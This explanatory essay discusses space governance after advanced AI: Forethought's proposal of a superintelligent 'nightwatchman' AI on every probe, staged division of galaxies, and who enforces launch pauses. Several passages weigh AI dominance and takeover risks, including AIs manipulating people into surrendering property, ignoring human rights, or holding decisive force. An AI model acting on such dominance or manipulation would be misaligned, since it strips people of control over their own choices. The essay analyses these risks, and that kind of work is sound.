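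A treaty could prevent a pause on launches from lasting forever by allowing them from a certain date unless a large majority of its members voted to extend the ban. Members who wanted more time would have to persuade the others, and a government that merely wanted to stay in charge couldn't prolong the pause by doing nothing.

### A nightwatchman on every probe

If people eventually leave, somebody has to enforce the rules where they arrive. Empires have held together when messages took up to about three months to arrive, but a message to the nearest star takes more than four years. If someone conquered a distant galaxy, the neighbours might not learn of it for millions of years, and might then prefer to strengthen their own defences rather than punish the aggressor.

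In August 2026, Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* proposed that every probe leaving the Solar System carry a superintelligent AI, the nightwatchman, to police the colony that the probe founds. The AI would keep a decisive strategic advantage over the colony. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a state that only protects people from force, theft and broken contracts.

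The nightwatchman would monitor the colony's industry and make sure that any new AI there was either aligned with it or unable to interfere with it. It would let a probe leave only if the probe carried a copy of the nightwatchman and followed the rules against wasteful racing. It would stop colonists from seizing other people's resources, creating astronomical amounts of suffering, or doing anything that might destroy the universe, such as triggering vacuum decay. (Forethought cites an estimate of about 25 percent for the chance that fully developed technology could be used to trigger it deliberately.) The colonists could govern themselves in everything else, and could ask the nightwatchman to enforce contracts with people in other star systems.

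The proposal may itself require a delay. Forethought wants people to settle the rules only after careful reflection, and thinks it may be better to wait until technology is close to its limits, when people will know which dangers the nightwatchmen have to prevent. Very slow probes and probes that can't replicate could leave sooner. But the nightwatchmen have to leave no later than the first probe capable of winning a race, since a colony with a head start might outrun or overpower them. People can transmit a later decision to probes that will obey it, but a message won't restrain a colony unless someone on site can enforce it.

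Forethought acknowledges that sending out the nightwatchmen is a lock-in event. A code that forbids too much and is too hard to change could stop moral and social progress across the universe, but one that is easy to change gives rogue groups a way around it. Forethought would let legitimate authorities send updates, for instance after a universal vote. Whoever controlled that channel would have power over every colony at once, which makes it an even more tempting target than the command keys of a launch programme. Colonies that lost contact would keep the last version they received.

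The nightwatchmen would also have to be extraordinarily reliable. Forethought wants the expected number of failures, across all settlements and the whole future, to be far below one. If there were one nightwatchman at each of Yudkowsky's 4 × 10²⁰ stars, each nightwatchman's lifetime chance of failure would have to be far below one in 4 × 10²⁰.

If every nightwatchman is a copy of the same design, a single flaw could endanger every colony at once. Using different designs would reduce this risk but make it more likely that at least one is flawed. Suppose each design has an independent 1 percent chance of a serious flaw. With one design, there is a 1 percent chance that every colony has a faulty nightwatchman. With ten, that chance almost vanishes, but the chance that some colonies have one rises to nearly 10 percent.

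Whether one nightwatchman design or ten would be safer depends on what a flaw could cause. If a flaw only makes nightwatchmen oppress their own colonies, ten designs are safer because most colonies would escape. If it lets someone trigger vacuum decay, one bad design could be enough to destroy everything within reach, and using ten designs makes having a bad one almost ten times as likely.

The surveillance might have to cover every large industrial facility in every star system, and some people would find any future under it worse. Forethought suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another, but then nothing would prevent a colony from causing enormous suffering. Forethought would probably oppose its own proposal without a guarantee that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow code.

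A nightwatchman resembles the police probes that an AI might use to hold galaxies in reserve, except that people live in the places it guards and decide how to use them, so it preserves their choices much better. But it still involves dominance, since it needs overwhelming force at every settled star. It also doesn't replace a pause, because someone in the Solar System still has to stop the first probe that tries to leave without a nightwatchman.

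### Dividing the stars in stages

The space governance supplement to *AI 2040: Plan A* briefly mentions the nightwatchman idea. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *Plan A* in July 2026 as a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The supplement and an epilogue consider who should get the stars. According to Astral Codex Ten, the team kept this material out of the main text because it feared that descriptions of galaxy auctions would put off policymakers in Washington.

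In the epilogue, people receive claims to space resources that they can sell. The supplement also suggests dividing the resources more slowly, with 10 percent handed out now, 10 percent in a century, 10 percent in a millennium, and so on. If the first round went badly, people could change the rules for the next.

The first stage would still hand out ten percent of the affectable universe, which is about 2 billion galaxies, or one for every four people alive. The last stages could also come very late. If each date were ten times as far off as the one before, the tenth share would be handed out in 10 billion years, when four-fifths of its galaxies would be out of reach. Assuming nobody set out for a galaxy before it had an owner, the whole schedule would lose about a tenth of the endowment, nearly all of it in the last two stages. Alien neighbours might take much of what remained. Waiting a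 million years and then handing out everything that was left would avoid almost all of this loss.

One critic of the epilogue objects to letting people sell their claims, because the richest people when advanced AI arrives could buy up the galaxies and keep them forever. When Russia privatised its state companies in the 1990s, it gave ordinary citizens vouchers. Many sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled much of the economy. The critic would make the claims impossible to sell, lease or pledge as collateral, much as the law already forbids selling organs.

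A ban on selling cosmic resources would prevent a few owners from buying everything, but it would also block trades that both sides wanted. Someone who has no use for a galaxy might reasonably prefer to trade it for a better life on Earth. The ban would also need an enforcer who could recognise disguised sales, such as a thousand-year promise to follow another owner's instructions.

The critic also suggests assigning only the stars within 1,000 light-years at first, and letting a later contest or civic process assign each further shell of the same thickness. The first region contains roughly ten million stars, or one for every 800 people, which is plenty to live on. It is only about one part in 40 trillion of Yudkowsky's total, so humanity would lose almost nothing by making a mistake in dividing it.

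The difficulty is the number of shells, more than 16 million. If people assigned one shell a year and nobody left for a shell before it was assigned, humanity would lose about 0.3 percent of the reachable galaxies. At one a century it would lose about a quarter, and at one every thousand years about four-fifths. The boundaries would also cut the Andromeda galaxy into well over a hundred slices. Shells that grew thicker with distance would keep the cautious start and avoid most of these problems.

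Repeated rounds give people a reason to prepare for the next one. If every person gets a share, someone could make thousands of copies of themselves, or raise children designed to vote as they do. The critic suggests counting copies as one person, which addresses exact copies but not designed children. A separate worry, raised in the supplement, is that people who expect a division based on bargaining power will compete for power as advanced AI arrives instead of cooperating to make it safe. Putting off most of the division lowers the immediate stakes, but only if people believe that early winners won't be able to control the later rounds.

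A commenter on *A nightwatchman on every probe* proposed that a government multiply each person's resources by ten, see what went wrong, and then do it again, rather than give everyone a ten-billionth of the reachable universe. The commenter counted about seven further steps before people reached their share of a Dyson swarm. This would reveal problems while everyone was still near enough to correct them, but each step would also build up the industry that makes launches possible, which would make cheating easier.

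All these schemes assume that a claim to a galaxy will be honored. Some critics consider this absurd. They argue that property lasts only as long as somebody powerful enforces it, and that a superintelligence would have no more reason to respect a human title deed than humans have to respect the territory a dog marks out. Even an AI that nominally respected property could talk people into signing away their property. And an AI that cared about humanity might see no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that happened to exist when it was built.

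Others reply that if AIs reliably follow their makers' instructions, those instructions will probably tell them to obey the law, and property rights could survive as part of an unbroken legal order. AIs might also respect human property rights because violating them would weaken the rules AIs rely on among themselves. This is possible, but there is little reason to count on it unless people have successfully aligned the AIs. The risk that AIs will ignore human property rights is a good reason not to treat a galaxy deed as an investment, but it doesn't support early claims, since an AI that ignored those rights could also ignore its promise to hold the galaxies for humanity.

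### Policing one star system or the whole sky

Each arrangement needs someone to enforce it, but the enforcers' tasks differ greatly in size.

| Arrangement | What enforcers must prevent | Where | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI claims everything | Rival launches and intrusions into claimed galaxies | Everywhere reachable | Until humanity decides, perhaps forever |
| Pause or launch rules | Fast launches and large energy grabs | The Solar System | Until people agree to leave |
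| Nightwatchmen | Launches without one, then breaches of the code | The Solar System, then every settled star | Until settlements lose contact |
| Staged allocation | Settlement of unassigned stars, and any banned sales | The Solar System, then every settled region | Until the last stage |

An authority that policed the solar system would have nearly as much power over people alive today as one that also held billions of galaxies, because distant galaxies add no hold over Earth. If it could stop every launch and limit every energy supply, it could also dictate to governments.

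But an AI that claims everything needs that authority too, because it has to stop rivals from launching while it builds its own fleet. It then has the fleet as well. To launch quickly, it would also need vastly more energy than Earth gets from the Sun, whereas the enforcers of a pause could limit everyone, including themselves, to roughly that amount. If the enforcers abused their position, the galaxies would still be unclaimed, and people who later removed them would recover nearly everything. By the break-even calculation, a pause is better if enforcing it adds less risk of a permanent loss of control than an early claim does, give or take a few parts in 100 million for each century of waiting.

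Rival countries may be able to enforce a pause without a single dominant power by inspecting each other. Under Plan A, the United States and China would send auditors into each other's data centres, so neither would have to trust the other. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that they could track down 98.5 percent of existing AI chips. A launcher for fast probes should be much easier to find than a chip. But the plan's developers calculate that a country could use its remaining hidden chips to gain a decisive strategic advantage after somewhat more than a decade. Mutual inspection might therefore sustain a pause for ten or twenty years, after which the pause would need stronger enforcement.

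Plan A proposes giving fully aligned AIs what it calls the sovereignty layer of government. Human leaders would still make policy, but the AIs would control the nuclear missiles and refuse to fire them for someone attempting a coup. In the scenario, this handover happens before anyone divides up space, so the AIs could also refuse unauthorised space launches.

That is the dominance a pause was supposed to avoid, although these AIs would have the narrower job of preventing launches. People should not let an AI claim the galaxies unless they trust it with this narrower job, and if they do, it can guard the launch sites while they think.
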